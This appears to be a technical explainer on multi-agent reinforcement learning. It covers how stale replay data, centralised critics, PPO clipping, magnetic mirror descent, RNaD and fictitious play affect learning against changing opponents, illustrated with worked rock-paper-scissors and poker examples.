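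Later evidence on fingerprints is mixed. Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, added the training iteration as an input to the value network of MADDPG, a method described below, and found no improvement in a task where one agent guides another. In 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes fingerprints as a way to reduce the problem, and lists the policy version as another possible label. The policy version would suit opponents better than the exploration rate, at least in self-play, where the version is known.

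### Replacing old actions with current ones

Ahilan and Dayan's own solution was to rewrite the stored messages. In their main task, a speaker knows which of five coloured landmarks is the target and sends messages to a listener, who has to go there. As both agents learn, the meaning of the messages changes, and the buffer fills with messages in codes the speaker no longer uses. Before each update, the algorithm therefore feeds the speaker's original observation into the speaker's current policy and replaces the old message with the one the policy produces.

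Rewriting the stored messages works because a message doesn't change the physical state of the game, such as the positions of the landmarks and the listener, so the rest of the stored transition remains valid. Plain MADDPG settled at a score equivalent to reliably reaching about four of the five targets, while the version with rewritten messages reached all five more often.

If messages pass along a chain of speakers, the algorithm has to rewrite them in order, because each speaker's message depends on the one before. In a task with three speakers in a chain, this brought a large improvement over plain MADDPG, while rewriting each message separately brought no clear improvement.

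Ahilan and Dayan also tested the repair against a learning opponent, in a task where a speaker and a listener share a secret key and an eavesdropper tries to decode their messages without it. The allies' score rose when only they used rewriting and fell when only the eavesdropper did. The researchers found that rewriting let agents adapt quickly when their opponents changed policy. The allies even learned to ignore the key and exploit patterns in the eavesdropper's behaviour. Of the repair experiments covered so far, this one is the most relevant to opponents, although it is a single small task.

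Most moves in games can't be rewritten like this because they change what happens next. Suppose the opponent checked with the jack in an old hand of Kuhn poker, but its current policy would bet. If the learner replaces the check with a bet, the rest of the hand no longer fits. The buffer has no record of how the learner would have responded or who would have won. To fill in the rest, the learner needs the rules of the game or a learned model of them.

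### Conditioning on both players' actions

A more general approach leaves the opponent's old action unchanged and includes it as an input to the value function. The learner estimates Q(s,a,b), the value of state s when the learner plays a and the opponent plays b. The transition probability P(s′|s,a,b) stays the same when the opponent changes policy, so every old transition is still a valid sample of what follows from those actions in that state.

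In rock-paper-scissors, Q(a,b) is the table of nine payoffs, which the learner can fill in from rounds of any age. To choose a move, it also needs the opponent's current frequencies, which it can estimate from, say, the last 100 rounds. Each of those rounds helps it estimate the value of every action, including those it didn't play, so the standard error of its estimate for scissors is about 0.06, compared with 0.35 for the short buffer alone. The learner still adapts within about 67 rounds, as fast as with the short buffer alone.

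In longer games, the target also depends on what the opponent will do in the next state. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, dealt with this in MADDPG. It is an actor-critic method, which means that one network, the actor, chooses actions while another, the critic, estimates their value. Each agent has its own critic, so the agents can have opposing rewards. During training the critic sees what all the agents observed and did, and for this reason it is called a centralised critic. The actor sees only its own agent's observations, so the agent can play without the critic once training is over. With two players, the critic's target is

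$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(x',a',b')$$

where x′ stands for both players' observations in the next state. The stored transition supplies r and x′, but a′ and b′ come from slowly updated copies of the two players' current policies. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that the critic deals with a stationary environment. This is true of the transitions but not of the values, since the target changes whenever the opponent's policy changes b′.

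Littman's minimax-Q, described earlier, also learns Q(s,a,b), but its target assumes the opponent will choose the worst action for the learner. This worst case doesn't depend on how the opponent actually plays, so old transitions stay valid when the opponent's strategy changes. For the same reason, minimax-Q can't learn to exploit a weak opponent.

If the learner doesn't have access to the opponent's policy, it can learn an approximation. In MADDPG, it trains an additional network on the latest samples in the buffer to predict the other agent's actions from that agent's observations. In a speaker-listener task with three landmarks, agents that approximated each other's policies succeeded as often as agents that had access to the real ones, even though the speaker's model of the listener was fairly inaccurate. But the method requires the other agent's observations, which in poker include cards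 that an outside opponent would not reveal during play.

### Stale data in the actor's update

The actor can learn from stale data even with a perfect critic. In the original version of MADDPG, the actor's update takes the other agents' actions from the buffer. If a rock-paper-scissors learner knew all nine payoffs exactly but averaged them over the opponent's stored moves, it would keep playing paper for the same 6,667 rounds as before. Ahilan and Dayan avoid this by using a later correction, which draws the other agents' actions from their current policies when it updates the actor.

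The correction isn't enough when information is hidden. In the poker example, a critic given both hands values a call at 3 chips against a weak hand and −1 against a strong one, and these values never change. But the learner's actor isn't given the opponent's hand, so it averages over the hands in the buffer, where 91% of the old bets came from strong hands. It would keep folding for about 5,800 hands, just like a learner with no centralised critic. Drawing a new action for the opponent doesn't help because the opponent has already acted. The learner would have to weight the old hands, which adds noise, or play new ones.

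### How much do centralised critics help?

In the three-landmark task, Lowe and colleagues found that MADDPG brought the listener to the target 84% of the time, compared with 32% for DDPG, the single-agent method it extends, and 25% for DQN. Three policy gradient methods that learn without a replay buffer did even worse, at between 14% and 21%. Stale data can't explain their failure, so it probably isn't the whole explanation for DQN's either. Lowe and colleagues suspect the lack of a consistent training signal. The speaker is penalised when the listener goes the wrong way, even if the message was right.

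MADDPG also outperformed DDPG in a competitive chasing game. Its predators caught DDPG-trained prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG-trained prey 10.3 times. This comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from keeping old data valid, since MADDPG's critic also had more information.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical of centralised critics in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, in cooperative tasks, a centralised critic that sees every agent's full history gives the same policy gradient on average as separate critics, but a noisier one. A critic that sees the true state but not the histories can also be biased, because the agents act on what they remember, which the current state may not show. The type of critic made little difference in most of the benchmarks they tried. Their analysis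 assumes data from the current policies, so it doesn't cover the benefit of reusing old games, but it suggests that centralised critics have no general advantage on fresh data.

According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods often perform better. The paper gives MAPPO as an example, a multi-agent version of PPO that learns on-policy. Many of the newer methods have kept the centralised critic, so the critic's popularity doesn't depend on the replay buffer.

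### Learning the rules and simulating new games

If old games are reliable only about the rules, a learner can use them to learn the rules and then generate new games against the current opponent. NashDreamer (Holeček and Lisý, September 2026) does this for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. It adapts Dreamer, a family of single-agent systems that practise inside a learned world model, which is a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions.

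The world model in NashDreamer needs both players' actions, because without them it can't separate the opponent's strategy from the rules. In rock-paper-scissors, a model given only the learner's moves and rewards would learn that paper wins 80% of the time before the opponent switches strategy and 10% afterwards, as if the rules had changed. Holeček and Lisý warn that a strong adversary could exploit the gap between such a model and the real rules.

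In an experiment on rock-paper-scissors with some payoffs doubled, a model without access to the opponent's actions learned when the game ends, which moves are legal and what the players observe. It failed only on the rewards, the one quantity that depended on the opponent's move.

Each round of training in NashDreamer has four steps:

1. The current policies play 64 complete real games.
2. The world model trains on these games. It takes in both players' actions and observations, and learns to predict rewards, legal moves, the end of the game and what each player sees next. A separate network compresses each player's own observations and actions into a vector that stands for that player's information state.
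3. The policies play simulated games inside the model. Each one chooses moves from its own player's vector, so neither can see the other's hidden information. This step begins only after 1,000 or 2,000 rounds of training, when the model has become reasonably accurate.
4. The policies and a centralised critic learn from the real and simulated games together.

Every simulated game starts from the first move, for the same reason that Holeček and Lisý replay only complete games. If the model is accurate and both current policies play from the beginning, hidden cards occur in the right proportions without any weighting. The number of simulated games per real game increases with game length, from 5 in five-card Goofspiel to 28 in Battleship.

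In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of the game with hidden moves, RNaD inside NashDreamer matched the final exploitability of ordinary RNaD with about a quarter as many real moves. But it needed roughly ten times as many moves in total, counting simulated ones, so the method makes sense when real games are hard to get and computation is plentiful.

Training inside a learned world model may replace outdated information about the opponent with wrong information about the game. In Leduc poker, NashDreamer with its default settings did worse than ordinary RNaD because the model didn't correctly represent which cards the players had received. With adjusted settings, it came close to RNaD with replay, but the model still sometimes dealt the same card to both players.

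### Replay compared with no replay

To check that NashDreamer's advantage didn't come just from more training data, Holeček and Lisý gave ordinary RNaD a replay buffer. The buffer held 10,000 complete games, which the algorithm weighted to correct for changes in both players' policies. For every new game, RNaD trained on 26 old games from the buffer in thirteen-card Goofspiel and 40 in Battleship.

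Replay helped in Leduc poker and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe but not in the two largest games. Exact exploitability takes too much computation in those two games, so the researchers trained ten challengers against each finished policy from each seat. The earlier figures were averages over the challengers. The table below uses only the most successful challenger's result for each seat, which is closer to the worst case, and adds the two results. Lower is better, and the ranges are two standard deviations across ten training runs.

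| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship |
|---|---|---|
| RNaD without replay | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 1.155 ± 0.183 |
| RNaD with replay | 0.499 ± 0.074 | 1.223 ± 0.120 |
| RNaD inside NashDreamer | 0.168 ± 0.139 | 1.169 ± 0.256 |

On average, RNaD was more exploitable with replay than without it in both games, but the ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in direct matches. At the end of training, the version without replay won about 56% of its games against the version with replay in Goofspiel and 55% in Battleship, with ranges of less than two percentage points either way. However, lower exploitability doesn't always mean more wins in direct matches. In Goofspiel, RNaD inside NashDreamer was the least exploitable of the three but only broke even against ordinary RNaD.

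The games in this experiment's buffer were fairly recent. With 64 new games per update, it held about 156 updates' worth, out of 30,000 updates in total. But even small changes in policy add up when the weights multiply over a long game, as in the calculation for ten decisions. This fits the researchers' view that noisy weights were to blame. In Battleship, training broke down unless they clipped the weights. However, the games compared also differ in size and in how much information they hide from players, so the experiment can't show that length made the difference.

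The versions with and without replay used the same off-policy form of RNaD, with the same importance weights, and differed only in whether they had old games to learn from. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding a replay buffer to one algorithm. It does not compare on-policy with off-policy learning, so it is still unclear whether an algorithm designed to learn only from new games would have done better.

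## Which on-policy methods avoid the buffer?

The most widely used on-policy method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), doesn't keep a buffer of old games. It learns from one batch of new games, deletes the batch and plays again. This limits how stale its data can get, but two learners can still cycle through strategies as each adapts to the other. The methods designed to stop these cycles penalise a policy for moving too far from a reference policy.

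### PPO step by step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a training loop with four steps:

1. Collect a batch. The current policy plays a fixed number of moves in several copies of the game at once. For Atari, Schulman and colleagues used 8 copies and 128 steps, which gives 1,024 transitions.
2. Estimate advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the policy's average result from the same state. A critic network supplies that average, V(s).
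3. Update the policy. The algorithm goes through the batch a few times in small portions and takes one gradient step per portion. It made 3 passes for Atari and 10 for simulated robots.
4. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

Subtracting the average removes much of the noise of the basic policy gradient. If a policy wins 90% of its games from some position, another win there is weak evidence that the last move was good. PPO builds the advantage from the critic's one-step errors:

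$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

With λ = 0, the estimate relies on the critic's value for the next state, while with λ = 1 it uses all the rewards up to the end of the recorded segment. Intermediate values trade noise against errors in the critic. PPO deletes its games but keeps its critic, so in a long game with a low λ, the old opponent can still affect the estimate for a while through the critic's values.

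The policy then maximises the clipped objective

$$L=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π_old is the policy that played the batch, w_t is an importance weight, and ε is usually about 0.2. Suppose π_old played an action 10% of the time and its advantage is positive. The objective rises as the new policy increases that probability to 12%, and then goes flat. For a negative advantage it goes flat at 8%. The minimum means that clipping never hides a loss. If an update has pushed a good action's probability down to 5%, the gradient still pulls it back up.

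PPO uses the clip because it is on-policy only for its first gradient step on each batch, when w_t is 1 everywhere. In the Atari setting each batch provides 12 gradient steps, and the last 11 use games from a policy that has already changed. The weight corrects for how often the new policy would choose the recorded action, but not for the states it would reach or the moves it would make afterwards. Those errors stay small only while the two policies are close. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or other penalty. The second average is negative because the unclipped version did far worse than random on one task.

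The weight concerns only the learner's own policy. If the opponent changes in the middle of a batch, PPO doesn't correct for it.

### What happens when the opponent switches?

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent switches from playing rock 80% of the time to playing paper 80% of the time. Suppose PPO collects 1,000 rounds per batch and is playing paper about 93% of the time and the other two moves 3.3% each. The batch in progress at the switch mixes old and new rounds, and it still favours paper if less than two thirds of it is new. The next batch contains only new rounds, so PPO starts moving towards scissors at most about 1,667 rounds after the switch, compared with 6,667 for the learner with the 10,000-round buffer. PPO reacts sooner because it holds few old rounds, and a learner with a 1,000-round replay buffer would react just as soon.

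A learner with fresh data can still adapt slowly. The clip removes the incentive to raise the probability of scissors by more than a fifth per batch, so getting from 3.3% to 50% takes about 15 batches, or 15,000 rounds. If scissors had fallen to 0.1%, it would take about 35 batches. These figures are rough because gradient steps can overshoot the clip and the learner's results improve along the way.

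Smaller batches speed this up but make the estimates noisier. The standard error of the learner's estimate for scissors is 0.35 with 100 rounds, 0.11 with 1,000, and 0.035 with 10,000.

Discarding data also means playing more games. A DQN agent that draws 32 transitions for every step it plays uses each one 32 times on average before deleting it, while PPO used each Atari transition three times. This matters a great deal when games are hard to collect, as they are against human opponents, but less in simulation. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) introduced card-game simulators that run on graphics processors. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, even the slowest game produced about 20 million steps per second. The test used random moves, so training a network would be slower, but at such speeds a replay buffer saves little time.

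### Q-learning without a replay buffer

Parallel games can also replace the buffer in Q-learning. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called PQN, for parallelised Q-network. PQN plays many copies of a game at once, choosing the action with the highest estimated value except when it explores at random. After a few steps, it updates the network on the resulting transitions and discards them. Because the transitions come from many separate games, each batch has some of the variety that DQN gets from its buffer.

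PQN also drops the target network and uses LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed range, to keep training stable. Gallici and colleagues proved that LayerNorm and a small penalty on the weights make this kind of learning converge if the network is wide enough, even with off-policy data. The proof assumes a fixed environment. PQN's estimates also converged in Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem in which ordinary updates diverge.

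Its targets look further ahead than DQN's:

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\big[\lambda R_{t+1}+(1-\lambda)\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\big]$$

With λ = 0 this is the DQN target. The best setting on Atari was 0.65, which gives a reward five steps later a direct weight of about 12% in the target, before discounting. This helps with the stale targets described earlier. If an opponent changes its endgame, some of the new result reaches earlier positions in a single update instead of spreading back one step at a time.

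PQN is still off-policy, because it explores at random while learning the values of a policy that doesn't. But its batch comes from the agent's current policy, while DQN's buffer also holds data from old policies, collected over a long period. When Gallici and colleagues added a buffer of a million transitions to PQN, the final Atari performance was the same and training took about six times as long. So value learning doesn't need replay, at least where a simulator can run many games at once. *Hadamax Encoding*, a 2025 paper on Atari agents, builds on PQN's design.

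There is little evidence on how well PQN performs against opponents. Its multi-agent tests were cooperative, and the only opponents in them were the enemy units in a simplified version of StarCraft combat. Like DQN, PQN also cannot randomise.

### Two learners with perfect data can still cycle

PPO can randomise, but this isn't enough to reach an equilibrium. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that policy gradient methods in plain self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. An example with no data problems at all makes the reason clear. It uses magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced. Each player updates its policy by

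$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)]-\alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here q_t(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's current policy. KL(π,ρ), the sum over actions of π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)), measures how far π is from ρ and is zero when they are equal. The first term of the update favours actions that win. The second pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, called the magnet, with strength α. The third keeps each step small, and a larger η allows larger steps.

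At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) must be the same for all actions. This makes (1 + αη) log π equal to log π_t + αη log ρ + ηq_t, plus a constant, and therefore

$$\pi_{t+1}\ \propto\ \big[\pi_t\,\rho^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

Suppose two copies of a learner play rock-paper-scissors, both starting at 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, with η = 1. Against this mix rock is worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2. With α = 0 the magnet has no effect, and the update multiplies each probability by the exponential of its value:

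- rock: 0.5 × e^(−0.1) = 0.452
- paper: 0.3 × e^(0.3) = 0.405
- scissors: 0.2 × e^(−0.2) = 0.164

Dividing the three numbers by their sum, 1.021, gives a new policy of 44%, 40% and 16%. With α = 0.5 and a uniform magnet, the update first raises the numbers to the power 1/1.5 = 2/3, which evens them out, and the new policy is 41%, 38% and 21%. The magnet multiplies each action's number by the same amount, so it cancels in the division. Repeating these steps gives the following policies, listed as rock, paper, scissors.

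| Step | Policy, α = 0 | Exploitability | Policy, α = 0.5 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.34, 0.51, 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34, 0.42, 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.14, 0.62, 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.29, 0.39, 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.08, 0.38, 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.13, 0.12, 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.04 |

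Without the magnet, the most likely move goes from rock to paper to scissors, and the swings grow. Stale data can't be the cause, because each learner's update is computed from the other's exact current policy and the exact value of every move. Each update is correct for the opponent's current policy, but the opponent updates at the same time.

This growth occurs from any starting point except an exactly even mix. The three values always add up to zero, so multiplying the probabilities by the values' exponentials leaves the product of the three probabilities unchanged. Rescaling then divides that product by the cube of their sum (1.021 in the first step). The sum is at least 1, because eˣ is at least 1 + x and a policy's average payoff against its own copy is zero. It equals 1 only if the policy is exactly even, so otherwise the product falls with each step. The product is largest for an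 even mix, so the policy keeps moving away from equilibrium.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, proved a related result for games with hidden information. They studied a family of learning rules that includes the α = 0 update, in the limit of infinitely small steps. If the game has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, the policies keep returning close to where they started. Their average over time still approaches equilibrium, but averaging neural networks is difficult, so researchers want the final policy itself to converge. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) describes two main ways to achieve this. Optimistic methods change the update rule, but their guarantees often require such small steps that they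 are slow in practice. Regularisation instead adds a penalty, such as the magnet.

### Regularisation moves the equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors makes MMD look more accurate than it is because the game's equilibrium happens to match the uniform magnet. If rock beating scissors is worth 2 points instead of 1, the equilibrium becomes 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. With a uniform magnet and α = 0.5, MMD settles at about 34%, 44% and 22%, and a worst-case opponent can win 0.12 points per round from this policy. The point where MMD settles is called a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player favours better actions but still gives some probability to worse ones.

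A weaker magnet reduces the bias but slows the guaranteed convergence. With α = 0.1, exploitability falls to about 0.03. The guarantee given by Sokota and colleagues requires η to be at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in a one-move game. Under that condition, a measure of the distance to the resting point shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + ηα) per step. With L = 2 and the largest permitted η, the guaranteed time to halve that measure is about 11 steps for α = 0.5 and 278 for α = 0.1. The condition is conservative, since the worked example converged with η = 1, twice the permitted maximum for ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

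Sokota and colleagues also tried lowering α during training and letting the magnet follow the current policy. In small games, both variants kept approaching the Nash equilibrium.

### The entropy bonus in PPO

PPO already has a form of magnet, the optional entropy bonus that Schulman and colleagues included in its objective to encourage exploration. Entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how random a policy is and is highest when all actions are equally likely. Maximising it is the same as minimising the distance from a uniform magnet, so the bonus has the same effect as the magnet term in MMD. Rudolph and colleagues point out that PPO therefore has all three parts of the MMD update, since it also maximises expected value and uses the clip to limit the size of each step.

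If so, PPO's poor record in games with hidden information may be partly due to its settings. Schulman and colleagues gave the entropy bonus a coefficient of 0.01 on Atari and left it out for most of the robot tasks. Rudolph and colleagues note that MMD did well with much more entropy regularisation than is usual in single-agent problems, and they found that well-tuned PPO was competitive with more specialised methods. In self-play, the bonus damps the cycles as well as encouraging exploration.

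In games where most actions are bad, a uniform magnet pulls the policy towards those actions too. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the player has to walk across a grid to the square for the chosen move before time runs out. Most walks miss every square and forfeit the round. PPO kept forfeiting while its entropy bonus was strong. By the time the bonus had faded enough for PPO to reach the squares, it was too weak to make PPO mix its moves, and PPO settled near a pure strategy.

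The alternative magnet is a network whose weights are a running average of the policy's recent weights. When the policy stops forfeiting, the magnet gradually stops pulling towards forfeits. Since the average covers the moves the policy has cycled through, it still encourages mixing. This version of PPO converged within 2 million steps, while one with a steadily fading entropy bonus made no progress for about 7 million. In a biased rock-paper-scissors game without the grid, the methods ended up about equally exploitable, so the advantage depends on how many bad actions there are.

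### RNaD changes the rewards and resets the reference

Regularised Nash Dynamics (RNaD, also written R-NaD) comes from the 2020 paper by Perolat and colleagues. It changes the rewards of the game and leaves the learning rule alone. In a game with one simultaneous move, player i's reward becomes

$$r_i(a_i,a_{-i})-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\mu_i(a_i)}+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\mu_{-i}(a_{-i})}$$

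where μ is the reference policy. A player who chooses an action more often than the reference does pays a penalty, and the opponent receives it, so the game remains zero-sum. Suppose μ is uniform, α is 0.5 and the player's mix is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Playing rock then costs 0.5 × log(0.5/0.333) = 0.20 points, and playing scissors earns a bonus of 0.26.

In the changed game, learning converges instead of cycling, but to a shifted equilibrium, just like MMD with a fixed magnet. RNaD removes the shift by repeating three steps:

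1. Change the rewards using the current reference policy.
2. Train until the policies settle.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference.

The table shows exact solutions for the game in which rock beating scissors is worth 2 points, with α = 0.5 throughout.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
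| 2 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first round gives the same policy as MMD. Later rounds correct it even though α never falls, because each round measures the penalty from a better reference. When the reference is an equilibrium, neither player gains by leaving it, so the process stops there. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, a 2026 paper, gives a bound that explains why the steps shrink. If the reference has exploitability ε, the next solution is at most ε/α away from it, by a measure that generalises KL.

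In practice, researchers don't train each round to completion. In Leduc poker, Perolat and colleagues changed the reference every 75,000 steps and phased the new one in over the first half of each period to avoid a sudden jump in the rewards. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which used the same three steps to reach human expert level at Stratego.

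The rule that trains the policies in the second step is a separate choice, and RNaD usually uses NeuRD. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) uses PPO with a reference policy that resets periodically, and puts the penalty in the policy's objective rather than in the rewards. Its code differs from ordinary PPO self-play by about 20 lines. In the same paper, using PPO inside RNaD sometimes hurt performance in the smallest games but helped substantially in larger ones, which suggests that RNaD's weakness in the larger games came from NeuRD rather than the resetting reference.

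### What do the guarantees cover?

| Method | What the proof shows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | Fast convergence to a regularised equilibrium | Exact values, small enough steps |
| RNaD | The sequence of references converges to a Nash equilibrium | Exact solution in each round; every equilibrium gives every action some probability |
| Iterative MMD, the theoretical basis of NashPG | Each round moves closer to a Nash equilibrium, and the sequence converges to one | Exact solution in each round; some equilibrium gives every action some probability |
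| NashPG | Nothing | |

The condition on action probabilities excludes even Kuhn poker, where no equilibrium includes folding a king to a bet because doing so always loses money. Perolat and colleagues conjectured that RNaD's references converge without the condition, but they couldn't prove it. Their proof that learning converges within each round also assumes infinitely small steps.

For games with several moves, MMD's guarantee covers policies in sequence form, which describes a player by the probabilities of whole sequences of moves. A neural network instead gives separate action probabilities for each information state. Sokota and colleagues saw MMD converge in that form too, but had no proof. According to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kalogiannis and Farina have since narrowed this gap by proving convergence for policies that set probabilities at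 each information state.

Neural networks create other gaps between theory and practice. Their values are estimates from a limited number of games, so even a correct update rule receives noisy inputs. They also share weights between information states, so updating one state can change the others, which doesn't happen in a table. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* reports that extra training on one part of a game seemed to affect the rest and make the overall policy worse, so its agents go back to their original weights after each game. Yu and colleagues list further ways that NashPG departs from their proof. It stops each round after a fixed number of updates, and it weights the penalty at each information state by how often the players reach it, which depends on both policies. NashPG didn't diverge in any of the games they used to compare it with other methods,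 but this doesn't guarantee that it won't diverge in others.

The convergence results also assume self-play, in which both players follow the same rule. Against an opponent who isn't learning, resetting the reference moves the policy towards a best response. If the opponent plays rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, MMD with α = 0.5 and a fixed uniform magnet settles at 27% rock, 61% paper and 12% scissors, which earns 0.19 points per round out of a possible 0.4. If the reference resets to each solution, paper rises to 91% by the third round and continues towards 100%. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* observed the same gradual drift when training against a fixed opponent with a moving magnet, and found that other opponents could exploit the resulting policy. In this example, scissors is below 1% by the third round, so if the opponent switches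 to paper, the learner will be slow to shift to scissors even though all its data are fresh.

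## When should a learner remember past opponents?

A learner that always trains against the latest opponent can forget how to beat earlier ones, just as the policy in the last example almost stopped playing scissors. Researchers try to prevent this by keeping past opponents in training, either as an average of how they played or as saved copies that can play new games.

### Forgetting

Qin, Pang and Yu (2019), in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, trace the problem to how neural networks train. A gradient step changes all the weights at once, so training against a new opponent also disturbs what the network learned about old ones.

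Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, tested whether learners forget past opponents in a simulated chase between two drones, where the pursuer has to keep the evader in view. Each side trained only against the other's latest version. They saved the evader after 10,000 updates and tested later pursuers against it. The pursuer from the same point in training kept this evader in view 73% of the time, but the final pursuer did so only 54% of the time. In a second run, the figure fell from 71% to 43%. Stale data can't explain the decline, because both sides learned with a multi-agent version of PPO, which trains only on new games.

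A learner can also overfit to a single opponent it trained with. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on a grid, then swapped partners between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The average reward fell by 34% on the smallest map and by 72% on the largest.

### Fictitious play

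The oldest remedy is fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951. In every round, each player plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves.

The two buffered players in the earlier rock-paper-scissors model followed the same rule but remembered only the last 10,000 moves. They cycled forever, and the exploitability of the average in their buffers swung between 0.33 and 0.67. If they instead remember every move, both open with rock, and keep their current move when two moves are tied, they play paper for 3 rounds, scissors for 6, rock for 9, paper for 12, and so on. The runs get longer, but the history grows faster, so each run shifts the average less than the one before. The exploitability of the average falls to 0.08 after 100 rounds, 0.026 after 1,000 and 0.008 after 10,000.

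In fictitious play, a learner's average policy approaches equilibrium but its current policy does not, so the learner has to learn its own average policy and use that in real games.

The average converges because the game is zero-sum. Let x and y be the two players' average policies, and u the first player's payoff. The distance from equilibrium is

$$V=\max_a u(a,y)-\min_b u(x,b)$$

which adds up what the two players could gain by switching to a best response, and is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Let a\* and b\* be the current best responses, so that V = u(a\*,y) − u(x,b\*). If time runs continuously, x moves towards a\* and y towards b\*, both at a rate of 1/t, and

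$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\frac1t\big[u(a^*,b^*)-u(a^*,y)\big]-\frac1t\big[u(a^*,b^*)-u(x,b^*)\big]=-\frac Vt$$

The payoff when both players use their best responses, u(a\*,b\*), cancels because one player's gain is the other's loss. V therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/t, a rate that *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) credits to Harris. In games that aren't zero-sum, this term may not cancel, and Shapley found a game with three actions in which fictitious play never converges.

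Real play happens in whole rounds, which slows convergence. Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages still converge in every two-player zero-sum game. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that V shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, as it does in the rock-paper-scissors example. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted the conjecture with a ten-action game in which V shrinks only as fast as 1/∛t, even though no ties occur after the first move.

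Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) have since proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that fictitious play can converge even more slowly. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions in which V shrinks as the k-th root of 1/t. When k = 4, the game has 20 actions, and cutting V to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. They checked the proof in Lean.

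### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, adapted fictitious play to neural networks and games with many moves. In their method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), each agent has two networks, and each network has its own memory:

1. The first memory is an ordinary replay buffer with a window of recent transitions. A DQN trains on it and learns an approximate best response to the other player.
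2. The second memory holds the agent's own actions from the games in which it played its best response. A second network learns to imitate them, which gives the agent's average policy.

The second memory is a reservoir sample. Once its M slots are full, the algorithm stores the n-th entry with probability M/n, overwriting a random old one. Every best-response action the agent has taken is then equally likely to be in memory. Old entries remain useful because the average is supposed to cover the whole past.

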